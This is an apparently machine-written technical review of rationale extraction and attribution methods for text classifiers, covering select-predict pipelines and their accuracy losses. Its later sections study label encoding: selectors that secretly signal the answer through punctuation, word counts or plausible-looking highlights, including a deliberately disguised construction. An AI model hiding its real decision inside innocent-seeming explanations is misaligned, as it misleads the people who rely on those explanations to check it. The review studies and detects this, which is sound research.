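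Part of the shortfall is approximation error, since AUPRC on SST rose by almost nine points between 3 and 1,000 steps. Part comes from MultiRC's gold rationales, which are whole sentences and so include words like "the" that no formula should be expected to score highly. Some also arises because the model relies on words that an annotator would never mark. Sundararajan and colleagues examined a network that predicts what kind of answer a question calls for. Integrated gradients picked out "how many" in questions about numbers, but it also picked out "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, because the network had learned to rely on that name.

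A fixed formula has no trainable parameters, so it can't learn to highlight words that people would mark, such as "drags" and "fall flat", when the model relied on "Pellow". But this also leaves developers who want more readable rationales with few options. They can search for a better rationale for each text or change the model that the formula explains.

### Optimising a mask for each text

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, take the first option. Their method, MaRC, is one of the two whose passages a lawyer mostly rejected in the human rights study. It gives every word a mask value λ between 0 and 1 and blends the word's embedding with that of a padding token, the filler that models learn to ignore:

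kept text = λ × word + (1 − λ) × padding

removed text = (1 − λ) × word + λ × padding

Gradient descent then adjusts the mask values, with the model held fixed, to raise the label's score on the kept text (sufficiency) and lower it on the removed text (comprehensiveness). One penalty keeps the rationale short. Another encourages each word's value to spread to its neighbours along a bell curve, so the mask tends to select phrases rather than isolated words.

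Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on a BERT model that classifies full film reviews, comparing the phrases it extracted with fuller human highlights that covered 31 percent of the text. In the table's span F1 scores, a human-highlighted phrase counts as found only if its overlap with an extracted phrase is more than half of the text the two phrases cover together.

| Method | Token F1 | Span F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
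|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.415 | 0.022 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 | 0.496 | 0.047 |
| Integrated gradients (better of two versions) | 0.431 | 0.071 | 0.528 | 0.048 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.428 | 0.079 | 0.728 | −0.015 |

MaRC matched the human phrases best without having trained on any, though its span F1 of 0.163 is low. Shapley sampling was far ahead on comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß find this unsurprising because the method adds words one after another and measures how the output changes, which is close to what the faithfulness scores measure. The same could be said of MaRC, whose objective contains both scores. Removing MaRC's smoothness penalty cut span F1 from 0.163 to 0.091 and barely changed comprehensiveness, so here the penalty made the phrases more readable with little loss of faithfulness.

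MaRC is slow because it needs hundreds of passes through the model for each text. A single rationale for BERT can take two to three minutes, which may be acceptable for a court judgment but not for a site that moderates comments as they arrive.

### Copying the scores into a faster network

L2E ("Learning to Explain", from 2021) reduces the computation needed for each explanation by training a second network to imitate an attribution algorithm. According to Chan and colleagues, developers first train the task model, then compute attributions for its predictions, and finally train a language model to output similar scores from the text. Each explanation then takes one forward pass. *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (2021) uses nearly the same method. It trains a network about the size of the classifier to predict each token's integrated gradient, and shows examples in which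 this network makes prominent errors.

*Fast Explanations via Policy Gradient-Optimized Explainer* (Pan, Moniz and Chawla, 2024) also trains a fast explainer, using reinforcement learning to improve a probability distribution over which features to select. The explainer took over 97 percent less time and used 70 percent less memory than traditional methods that need only the model's outputs.

A model trained to imitate an attribution algorithm inherits that algorithm's errors and adds some of its own. It also goes out of date if developers retrain the classifier. It is hard to tell from Chan and colleagues' results how much faithfulness L2E loses. On all five datasets, its comprehensiveness was very poor, between 0.000 and 0.012, yet its sufficiency was nearly perfect, between 0.009 and 0.042. A very repetitive text could produce both scores, but five whole datasets are unlikely to. On SST,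 the four ordinary attribution formulas all had a sufficiency of 0.256 or worse on the same classifier. L2E's scores seem at least as likely to result from a measurement fault as from a real property of the method.

### Training the model to have cleaner gradients

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, leave the formula alone and change the model. They suspect that gradients are noisy partly because ordinary training does nothing to stop irrelevant words from having large ones. For every training example, their procedure computes the gradients, finds the k words with the lowest values and replaces each with the nearest preceding high-gradient word, which keeps the text the same length. The model then trains on both versions with the loss

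loss = classification error + λ × KL(output on original ‖ output on masked input)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of label probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Here λ is a fixed weight, which Ismail and colleagues set to 1. The model therefore learns to give the same answer without the words that are unimportant according to its gradients. This training doesn't require human highlights.

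Ismail and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, an older design than BERT. On Movies, the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients rose from 0.265 to 0.306, and its sufficiency improved from 0.054 to 0.002. The gains on e-SNLI were smaller. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.099 to 0.104, and sufficiency improved from 0.461 to 0.419, which is still worse than the 0.366 for randomly chosen words.

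Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger transformer model and three-step integrated gradients. Sufficiency improved on all five datasets, including from 0.258 to 0.113 on SST. Comprehensiveness rose on only two and fell slightly on the other three. This pattern fits the loss, which rewards the model for keeping its answer when only the important words remain but never penalises it for keeping its answer when those words are removed. Accuracy or F1 stayed within about a point of the score from ordinary training, sometimes above it and sometimes below.

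The training needs twice the memory and takes longer. In Ismail and colleagues' image experiment, each pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24. More fundamentally, the procedure explains a new model, so it can't help someone account for decisions an existing model has already made. It also does little to improve plausibility. When Chan and colleagues added an objective that pushed the attributions towards human highlights, AUPRC on SST was 50.4, compared with 51.4 without it.

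### Replacing words instead of deleting them

LIME, occlusion and Shapley sampling all run the model on texts with words missing. A classifier may respond unpredictably to a fragment like "movie bad", which distorts the scores. LIME has a further problem with short texts, because a four-word sentence has only sixteen possible versions. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) found that having so few versions made LIME's explanations unstable and unfaithful on short inputs, and proposed generating realistic neighbouring texts instead.

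*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to fill in the masked words. For each explanation, Claude writes twenty versions of the text, leaving the unmasked words unchanged. Half use replacements that should preserve the predicted label, and half use replacements that should flip it, such as "great" for "terrible". LIME then fits its linear model as before. An earlier method, LLiMe, had a language model paraphrase the whole text, but when several words change at once, the linear model can't separate their effects on the prediction.

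The test covered 150 texts that BERT classifiers had labelled correctly. The table gives ROC-AUC, the probability that a word marked by annotators scores higher than an unmarked one (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | Film sentiment | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (estimated Shapley values) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
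| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The advantage over ordinary LIME is large. LIME's word deletion is especially unsuited to the grammar task, since removing a word from a faulty sentence usually leaves it faulty. The lead over integrated gradients is less certain, since it is only 0.016 on sentiment, with 50 texts per task, and disappears on sentiment and hate speech when GPT-4.1 writes the replacements. Integrated gradients scored higher on both of those tasks on a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve.

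All of these numbers measure agreement with people, although Mihaila and colleagues call them evidence of fidelity. The method also masks words such as strong sentiment terms more often, on the assumption that they matter, which may push its scores towards human choices whatever the classifier relies on. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would have tested more directly whether fluent replacements make LIME more faithful.

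Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a model's response given the full prompt with its probability when one token is unknown. They calculate the second probability by averaging over every token that could fill that position, weighted by its probability in context, so they don't have to choose a replacement. The token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Computing it requires the model's probabilities for every possible token, which are easy to get from a model running on one's own computer but not through a chatbot.

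## How do select-predict pipelines work, and why do they lose accuracy?

A select-predict pipeline consists of two networks. The selector reads the whole text and picks some of the words, and the predictor chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers use attribution algorithms to work out what a model relied on after it has been trained, whereas a pipeline restricts what the predictor can rely on. Pipelines are usually less accurate than models that read the whole text, but estimates of the loss vary widely, from 1 to 16 percentage points for one pipeline on one dataset.

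### The selector, the mask and the predictor

Lei and colleagues built their selector from a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and gives each word a probability of being kept. For every word, the program draws a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop) with that probability. The row of ones and zeros is the mask, written z. For "the plot is dull but the acting is superb", the mask 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 passes "acting is superb" to the predictor. The draws are independent in the simpler version of the selector. In the other version, each draw depends on the earlier ones, so the selector can learn to finish a phrase or to skip a word it has already picked.

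The selector and the predictor learn together by reducing a single cost:

cost = (prediction − correct answer)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches between kept and dropped)

The first term pushes the selector to pick words that are enough for a correct prediction. It uses squared error because the main task was to predict beer ratings, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A classifier would use its usual classification error instead. Without the second term, the selector could keep the whole text, and the pipeline would be an ordinary model. The third term favours phrases over scattered words.

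Lei and colleagues set λ₁, the penalty for each selected word, to about 0.0003 and λ₂, the penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, to twice that. "Acting is superb" has three words and one switch, so its penalty is 0.0015. "Plot", "acting" and "superb" are also three words, but selecting them separately takes five switches, so the penalty is 0.0039. These penalties are large enough to matter because the best full-text model had an average squared error of only 0.0087.

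The pipeline's error was close to the full-text model's, even though it kept few words. When it predicted the rating for appearance, 96 percent of the words it picked came from sentences that people had labelled as being about appearance, compared with 81 percent for a baseline that picked words by their attention weights. To get these results, Lei and colleagues had to choose reviews in which the ratings for different aspects diverged. In the full collection, beers rated highly for smell are usually rated highly for appearance too, so the model can pick words about the wrong aspect.

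### Why gradients don't reach the selector

Neural networks learn from gradients of the loss. This works for the predictor, but not for a selector that makes yes/no choices. Raising the probability of keeping "superb" from 0.60 to 0.61 almost always leaves the drawn mask unchanged, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero.

The average cost over all possible masks does change smoothly with the probabilities. But a nine-word text has 512 possible masks, and a beer review of average length (145 words) has more than 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore used a method in the style of REINFORCE, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that estimates the gradient from a few sampled masks. It relies on the identity

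gradient of the average cost = average of [cost(z) × gradient of log p(z | x)]

where p(z | x) is the selector's probability of drawing mask z for text x. The right-hand side needs only the cost of each sampled mask and the gradient of its log-probability, which is easy to compute.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the only choice is whether to keep "superb", the selector keeps it with probability 0.5, and the loss is 0.1 with the word and 0.9 without it. The true gradient is −0.8, so training should make the selector more likely to keep the word. A draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of +0.2, and a draw that drops it gives −1.8. These average −0.8, but the first makes the selector less likely to keep the word. In a real text, a single loss also has to provide feedback on a hundred or more choices.

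Training the two networks together can also cause "interlocking", which Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) list among the common faults of pipelines in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*. At the start, the selector picks words almost at random. If the predictor adapts to these poor selections too quickly, better selections may bring no improvement because the predictor hasn't learned to use them, and both networks can get stuck. A2R, a pipeline from 2021, adds a second predictor with softer access to the text to try to prevent this.

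### Partly open switches

Another remedy is to replace the yes/no choice with a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the word's vector. Small changes in the selector then change the cost. The Gumbel-softmax method computes this number from the selector's probability p and a random number u, drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

z = sigmoid([log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u))] / τ)

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lowering the temperature τ pushes z closer to 0 or 1. With p = 0.7 and u = 0.5, a temperature of 1 gives z = 0.7, and a temperature of 0.1 gives z = 0.9998. All the randomness comes from u, which doesn't depend on the selector, so gradients can pass through the formula. But z never reaches exactly zero, so the predictor still receives some information about every word. Rounding z would prevent this but would bias the gradient.

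Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed the HardKuma distribution to produce exact zeros and ones while still letting gradients through. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b. A random u then goes through three steps:

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2 × k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The first step produces a number between 0 and 1 that follows the Kumaraswamy distribution, whose shape depends on a and b. The second stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1. With a = b = 0.5, three draws come out as follows:

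| u | k | t | h | Effect on the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 | dropped |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 | dimmed |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 | kept |

At these settings, the selector drops the word in 16 percent of draws, keeps it fully in 21 percent and keeps it partially in the rest. By changing a and b, it can learn to keep or drop a word almost every time. Gradients from the predictor reach the selector only through draws that keep the word partially, because the other draws are clipped.

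HardKuma also makes rationale length easier to control. The probability of an exact zero has a simple formula, so the expected number of kept words can be included directly in the training loss. The length penalty then rises during training when the selector keeps more than the target share of words and falls when it keeps less. When Bastings and colleagues tried the same control with REINFORCE, training became unstable, and the selector sometimes kept every word. In beer reviews, with both methods keeping 7 percent of the text, 90 percent of the words HardKuma selected for "palate" came from the right sentences, compared with 81 percent for REINFORCE.

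Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, control length differently. Their selector picks whole sentences. Its objective comes from the information bottleneck, the principle of passing on as little of the input as possible while keeping what predicts the label. In practice, the developer chooses a prior, such as a 20 percent chance of keeping any sentence, and the selector pays for departing from it:

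penalty for one sentence = KL(selector's probability of keeping it ‖ 0.2)

The penalty is zero when the selector keeps the sentence with probability 0.2, and it rises to 1.15 at a probability of 0.9. It also rises below 0.2, reaching 0.18 at a probability of 0.01. This pulls the selector towards a chosen rate but still lets it keep a sentence with higher probability if that improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. Lei and colleagues' length penalty, by contrast, always rewards dropping another word. The new penalty doesn't solve the gradient problem, so the method still needs an estimator such as Gumbel-softmax.

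### FRESH trains the parts separately

*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain et al., 2020) introduces FRESH, a method that avoids joint training. FRESH starts with an ordinary classifier trained on full texts. An attribution method, such as gradients or the classifier's attention weights, scores the words for importance, and a cut-off rule, such as keeping the top-scoring k%, turns the scores into a highlight. A new classifier then trains on the highlighted words alone, with the original labels. Developers can also train a tagger to reproduce the highlights, which lets them mix in human annotations.

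Every stage is ordinary supervised learning, with no sampled masks and no interlocking. The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the rationale explains the prediction of the last classifier, which receives only the rationale as input. Poor scores make the last classifier less accurate, but the rationale is still guaranteed to be faithful. Jain and colleagues found FRESH more accurate than the pipelines of Lei and Bastings, which they rebuilt with BERT for a fair comparison. The rationales contained 20 percent of the text on SST and MultiRC and 30 percent on Movies.

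### What a pipeline guarantees

The prediction is f(x ⊙ z), where f is the predictor and x ⊙ z is the text with every unselected token hidden. This guarantees only that changing an unselected token can't change the prediction if the mask stays the same.

A select-predict pipeline is faithful only if it hides the unselected words before any network mixes information between words. In a transformer such as BERT, the vector for "superb" also carries information about "dull" and every other word in the text. If the pipeline selected "superb" and passed on this vector, the predictor would still receive information about the hidden words.

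The guarantee also requires the mask to stay the same. The selector reads the full text, so changing "dull" to "brilliant" could change which words it picks, and thereby the prediction. In an extreme case, the selector signals the answer through its choice of words, regardless of what they mean. The guarantee does not show that the predictor used every selected word, or that the hidden text held no further evidence. Chan and colleagues therefore say that pipelines guarantee sufficiency but not comprehensiveness.

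### The loss that Chan and colleagues measured

Chan and colleagues compared FRESH and A2R with a model that reads the full input. All three used BigBird, a transformer that can process up to 4,096 tokens at once. The table gives accuracy for SST and CoS-E, macro F1 for the other datasets, and the spread across runs.

| Dataset | Full input | FRESH | A2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 ± 0.6 | 78.8 ± 6.5 | 79.4 ± 11.7 |
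| Movies | 95.3 ± 0.7 | 94.0 ± 1.4 | 79.8 ± 7.1 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 ± 1.3 | 24.8 ± 3.5 | 21.8 ± 1.3 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 ± 0.6 | 64.5 ± 3.4 | 36.4 ± 0.0 |
| e-SNLI | 90.8 ± 0.3 | 72.9 ± 8.7 | 52.7 ± 14.1 |

Some of these losses are enormous. On CoS-E, where guessing among five answers gives 20 percent, both pipelines are close to chance.

But each figure is an average over three training runs and the same five rationale lengths used for the faithfulness scores, from 1 to 50 percent of the text. Rationale length determines how much of the text a pipeline's predictor can read, while it doesn't affect the accuracy of a model that reads the full text. The next table gives the number of tokens the predictor receives at each rationale length for a text of average length, rounded up.

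| Dataset | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| SST | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| CoS-E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| MultiRC | 4 | 16 | 31 | 61 | 152 |
| Movies | 8 | 39 | 78 | 155 | 387 |

At two of the five lengths, the SST predictor has to judge a film from one word. On e-SNLI, it has to decide from one word whether two sentences contradict each other, which it can't do for most pairs. This explanation fits FRESH's losses well, which were 1.3 points on Movies and 5.3 on MultiRC, where the texts are long, but 15 on SST, 18 on e-SNLI and 39 on CoS-E. On SST, FRESH could have reached 93 percent with half the text and still averaged 78.8 if it averaged about 75 percent at the four shorter lengths, which is believable for one to four words.

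Averaging over rationale lengths can't explain all of the loss on CoS-E. If FRESH was at chance for the four shortest lengths and beat chance only with half the text, it would have needed 44 percent accuracy at that length to average 24.8, which is still almost 20 points below the full-input model. By the same calculation, A2R couldn't have exceeded 29 percent at any length unless it fell below chance at another. One possible cause is that each candidate answer is joined to the question. If the cut-off applies to the joined text, the predictor may often have to choose between answers that aren't in its input.

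A2R's results look more like failed training. It lost 16 points on Movies and 33 on MultiRC, although rationales from these long texts usually contain dozens of words. Its MultiRC score was 36.39, with a spread of 0.00 across runs. A predictor that gives the same answer to every question gets this macro F1 if that answer is right about 57 percent of the time, so A2R had probably collapsed to a constant answer in every run.

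Chan and colleagues also tested a version of FRESH whose selector was trained on human highlights. On Movies, this selector matched the annotators' choices almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 94, but the predictor's score still fell from 94.0 to 74.8, with a spread of 12. On MultiRC it fell from 64.5 to 38.4. The predictor received as many words as before and, by human standards, better ones, so missing evidence probably didn't cause the drop. Apparently a predictor can fail to learn even when it is trained separately from the selector.

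FRESH was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because its highlights came from the crude three-step version of integrated gradients. Chan and colleagues call their version of FRESH stronger than the original because it passes the highlights directly to the predictor, with no tagger in between to add errors. That may be true, but a better attribution method might have made it stronger still.

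### What other papers measured

Other papers report much smaller losses, and one reports a gain.

| Source | Task and measure | Full text | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Finding similar questions, mean average precision | 53.0 (question body) | 55.6 |
| Bastings and colleagues | SST with five classes, accuracy | 47.4 | 45.8 (HardKuma), 42.2 (REINFORCE) |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | Movies, F1 | 96.5 | 93.0 (two-part pipeline), 95.5 (A2R) |
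| Brinner and Zarrieß | Biology abstracts, F1 | 77.6 | 75.3 (two-part pipeline), 65.4 (A2R) |

The gain comes from AskUbuntu, a technical help forum, where the task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. The posts are full of irrelevant detail, and keeping a third of the words gave better results than using the whole body of each post, so hiding text can sometimes help. However, the comparison favors the pipeline, because it could apparently pick words from the title too. Using titles alone scored higher still, at 60.0.

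Bastings and colleagues provide the cleanest measurement on short texts. Their version of SST has five grades of sentiment, which makes it harder than the usual one. HardKuma lost 1.6 points when it kept about 40 percent of the text, while the full-text model's own results varied by 0.8. REINFORCE lost 5.2 points at the same length, so much of its loss must come from training rather than from the missing words. HardKuma has a small advantage here because it can pass on words at partial weight even after training. Bastings and colleagues also report a loss of only one point on SNLI, the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI, but there they removed links between words rather than the words themselves.

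Three papers report very different figures for A2R on Movies. Chan and colleagues report 79.8. In *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023) rebuilt A2R with BERT, kept the top 20 percent of tokens and got an accuracy of 84.0 over five runs, with a spread of 2.9. They quote the same accuracy for Paranjape and colleagues' method. Brinner and Zarrieß then used Storek and colleagues' code and got 95.5, one point below an ordinary classifier.

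If Brinner and Zarrieß kept the code's usual rationale length of 20 percent, length can't explain the gap between the last two. How they handled long reviews may explain some of it. BERT reads about 510 tokens at a time, fewer than the average review contains. Brinner and Zarrieß split each long review into overlapping parts and combined the results, so the model read the whole review. Storek and colleagues mention the limit only as a drawback of BERT, and their version may have cut reviews short.

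More seriously, the 95.5 may not be the accuracy of predicting from selected words. A2R has two predictors, one of which has softer access to the whole text, and Brinner and Zarrieß don't specify which one they scored. Their two-part pipeline, which follows Lei and colleagues' design, is a safer guide because it has only one predictor. It lost 3.5 points on Movies, or seven of the 200 test reviews, and 2.3 points on the biology abstracts.

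Storek and colleagues' version of A2R, which selects whole sentences, reached an accuracy of 66.1 on MultiRC, about nine points better than always giving the more common answer. A2R can therefore learn the task. Accuracy isn't directly comparable with macro F1, but Chan and colleagues' macro F1 of 36.4 looks like a failure of their training runs rather than a limit of the method.

### How much does each cause contribute?

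Hiding text from the predictor seems to lower scores by about one to four points when training succeeds and the predictor sees a reasonable share of the words. The losses for HardKuma on SST, FRESH on Movies, and Brinner and Zarrieß's two-part pipeline all fall in this range. These tasks suit pipelines because a few phrases are usually enough to determine the answer. Scores could drop more on tasks that require comparing sentences, but none of these papers measures that loss cleanly.

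Unstable training can lower a model's score by a few points or leave it with almost no ability to do the task. Replacing REINFORCE with HardKuma recovered 3.6 points at the same rationale length. When Storek and colleagues trained A2R on 40,000 film reviews, its accuracy was 82.4, with a spread of 8.6 between runs. Replacing some unimportant words in the rationale with random ones during training raised accuracy to 87.9 and cut the spread to 1.8, with the same share of text hidden. Failed training probably also accounts for nearly all of the 33 points that A2R lost on MultiRC and most of the 16 it lost on Movies.

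The protocol is probably the main reason FRESH loses 15 points on SST and 18 on e-SNLI. Chan and colleagues report only the average over the five lengths, so the exact share of the loss due to the protocol is unknown, and the large spreads suggest that some runs also trained badly. Accuracy at each length would settle how much the protocol contributes on these two datasets. It would also help with CoS-E, because if the pipeline still performs near chance with half the question visible, it must have some other fault.

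## Does predicting from the selected words alone make a rationale faithful?

A select-predict pipeline guarantees that the predictor sees only the selected words, but not that it uses their meaning. The words can cause the prediction without explaining it, because the selector reads the whole text and can work out the answer itself, then signal it to the predictor through its choice of words. Researchers call this label encoding.

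### A code made of full stops

Suppose a selector keeps only a full stop when a review is positive, and only the word "the" when it is negative. The predictor learns that "." means positive, and the pipeline becomes as accurate as the selector's own classification of the review. The full stop was the predictor's only input, but the highlight doesn't show the user what was positive about the review.

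This happens in practice. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a pipeline of Lei and colleagues' design selected only "." from a positive review of a beer's appearance and predicted the right label. They admit that they cherry-picked the example. In *FR*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) give another, in which the entire rationale for a negative verdict on a beer's aroma was "-", although the reviewer had complained of "stale cereal grains".

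The usual length penalties encourage such codes. With the settings that Lei and colleagues used, selecting "acting is superb" at the end of a review incurs a penalty of 0.0015, while selecting only a final full stop incurs 0.0009. If both selections lead to the right answer, training favours the full stop.

The code can arise without anyone designing it, because training can amplify a chance correlation. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, so the presence of a full stop doesn't help predict the label. Early in training, the selector picks words almost at random and happens to keep a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. Now 60 percent of the rationales with a full stop come from positive reviews, so the predictor starts to treat "." as a weak sign of a positive review. The selector's loss is then lower whenever it keeps a full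 stop in a positive review or drops one from a negative review, so training widens the gap between how often it keeps them in each class.

Liu, Niu and colleagues express this with conditional probabilities. Write T for a meaningless pattern such as the full stop, Y for the label and g for the selector. Then

P(Y | T) = P(Y), but P(Y | T, g) can differ from P(Y)

The pattern is unrelated to the label in the original texts but can be correlated with it in the texts that the selector passes on, so cleaning the dataset can't prevent the correlation.

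### What readers take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that an explanation consists of the chain of causes behind a decision and the intention that people read into that chain. A pipeline's highlight shows the causes accurately, because the predictor received only those words. But people who see it assume that the selector gathered the important passages and the predictor then weighed them. If the selector had already made the decision, the highlight misleads them even though it is faithful by the usual definition.

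A "Trojan explanation" is a highlight that carries information in a way its readers don't expect. The position of the highlighted words, or the number of commas among them, might encode the label. A selector can also signal one label by leaving out the evidence for every other label.

To test whether real pipelines allow this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate network to guess each pipeline's prediction from the mask alone, which shows the positions the selector kept but none of the words. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent, with a dash where training didn't converge.

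| Task | Guessing | Lei and colleagues' pipeline | Bastings and colleagues' pipeline | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review snippets (SST, two labels) | 50 | 59.7 | 62.8 | 52.2 |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 50 | 69.1 | – | 54.2 |
| News topics (AG News) | 25 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 35.4 |

The masks carry some information about the label. FRESH, which trains its parts separately, has masks that carry less of it than those of the jointly trained pipelines on all three tasks. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that these results don't prove the predictors use the information. The masks could also carry it without the selector encoding the label in them, for example if reviewers tend to put praise and complaints in different places.

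A selector can also make the decision itself without using a code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a mixed review of a book holder, which the reviewer finds sturdy but a little expensive, with clamps that tend to fall off. If the selector passes on only the word "nice", the predictor can only answer "positive". The highlight looks reasonable because the word does express approval, but the selector has already weighed the good points against the bad, so a user can't tell whether the sturdiness counted.

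People might reasonably take a highlight as either a summary made before the decision or evidence chosen afterwards to support it. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a pipeline guarantees neither if its selector is trained on the task itself. To produce a summary in this sense, the selector would have to choose words without knowing what question the predictor will answer, and they knew of no pipeline that worked this way.

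### A sensible highlight can hide a code

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that a selector can encode the answer without choosing anything as suspicious as a full stop. Its example starts with an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text. A selector keeps the first word if the classifier answers "positive" and the first two if it answers "negative", and a predictor learns to recover the answer from the number of words. This pipeline is as accurate and as opaque as the classifier.

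They then disguise it. The selector still runs the hidden classifier, but now it keeps the three most positive words in the text if the answer is "positive" and the three most negative if it is "negative". A reader would find these highlights sensible, so they would probably score well for plausibility. They finally train a single network to imitate both the classifier and the selection rule, so the classifier is no longer a separate step and the result looks like any other pipeline.

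Zheng and colleagues trace the problem to the selector being a black box. They argue that if nobody understands why it picked certain words, accepting its rationale is no different from accepting an unexplained prediction. That goes a little too far, since knowing which words the predictor did not see is still somewhat useful. But their construction proves that restricting the predictor's input isn't enough to make a model interpretable.

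They also tested how well people can understand real selectors. They trained Lei and colleagues' pipeline and the HardKuma pipeline of Bastings and colleagues on SST with five grades of sentiment, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Human checkers judged that 91 of 100 such replacements left the sentiment intact, and that the same rationale would still be suitable in those 91. When a replacement left the prediction the same, the selected words still changed in 33.5 percent of cases for HardKuma and 22.6 percent for Lei and colleagues' pipeline. With HardKuma, over 70 percent of the changes in selection were at words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away.

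In a small user study, graduate students who knew machine learning looked at ten real selections. They then tried to match original and altered sentences to the highlights the selector had produced for each. They got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give about 40.

These results show that people can't easily check a selector by watching what it does, but they don't show that the selectors were encoding labels. A selector that chooses words for the evidence they provide could still be inconsistent about a borderline word, and matching two nearly identical highlights to two nearly identical sentences is a hard test.

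### Checking what the selector leaves behind

If the selector passes on only a full stop, the real evidence stays in the unselected text. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, use this to detect label encoding, which they call degeneration. They add a third network, the complement predictor, that tries to predict the label from the words left behind. The selector pays a penalty unless the complement predictor does clearly worse than the main one:

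penalty = max(0, predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h)

where h is the required gap. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector passes on only ".". The predictor reads the code with a loss of 0.1, but the complement predictor finds "superb" in the remaining text and also has a loss of 0.1, so the penalty is 0.5. If the selector passes on "acting is superb" instead, the complement predictor is reduced to guessing, its loss rises to about 0.7, and the penalty disappears.

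Yu, Chang and colleagues paired this with a selector that receives a full-text classifier's answer before choosing words. This makes it easier for the selector to find evidence for that answer, but also to encode the answer in its choice of words. Without the complement predictor, the selector kept about eight words from short passages about a beer's appearance, and the predictor reached 87.0 percent accuracy from them, compared with 87.1 percent from the full text. But a separate classifier trained on the leftover words reached 85.8 percent. After random selection, the leftover words gave 83.1 percent, so the selector removed less of the evidence than random selection did. Adding the complement predictor cut the leftover accuracy to 73.6 percent and lowered the main predictor's accuracy by 1.7 points.

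Human readers also guessed the sentiment from the leftover words less often, 58.0 percent of the time compared with 63.5 percent for the words left over by Lei and colleagues' pipeline, and they more often said they didn't have enough information.

The complement predictor forces the selector to include the evidence, but it can't force the main predictor to use it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a selector could pass on all the evidence along with its signal of one or two opening words, and the predictor could still use only the signal. The highlight would then look more convincing, which would make the code harder to notice.

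### Selecting evidence for each label

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduces CAR, a method that makes codes easy to imitate. CAR looks for evidence for each label separately. For the label "positive", one selector chooses words from positive reviews, while a rival selector chooses words from negative reviews that could pass as coming from positive ones. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two selectors' choices apart.

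Selecting a full stop doesn't help in this contest, because negative reviews contain full stops too and the rival selector can also pick them. "Superb" is much harder to copy because few negative reviews contain it. The selector for positive reviews therefore does best by choosing words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones. Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently of one another and selectors pick each word independently. The proof doesn't cover codes that depend on word order or combinations of words.

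CAR can also show both sides of a mixed review. For a beer whose appearance was rated positively, it highlighted a head "with excellent retention" as evidence for the rating and "really light body like water" as evidence against it.

With about a tenth of the text selected, CAR's token F1 was 59.9 for appearance and 50.9 for palate, compared with 56.2 and 47.5 for the basic pipeline. For aroma, CAR scored much lower than the pipeline, 40.1 against 57.3. Chang and colleagues suggest that the human highlights for aroma often mix praise with criticism, so a method that selects only one of the two will miss some of the highlighted words.

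### Keeping the predictor from learning a code

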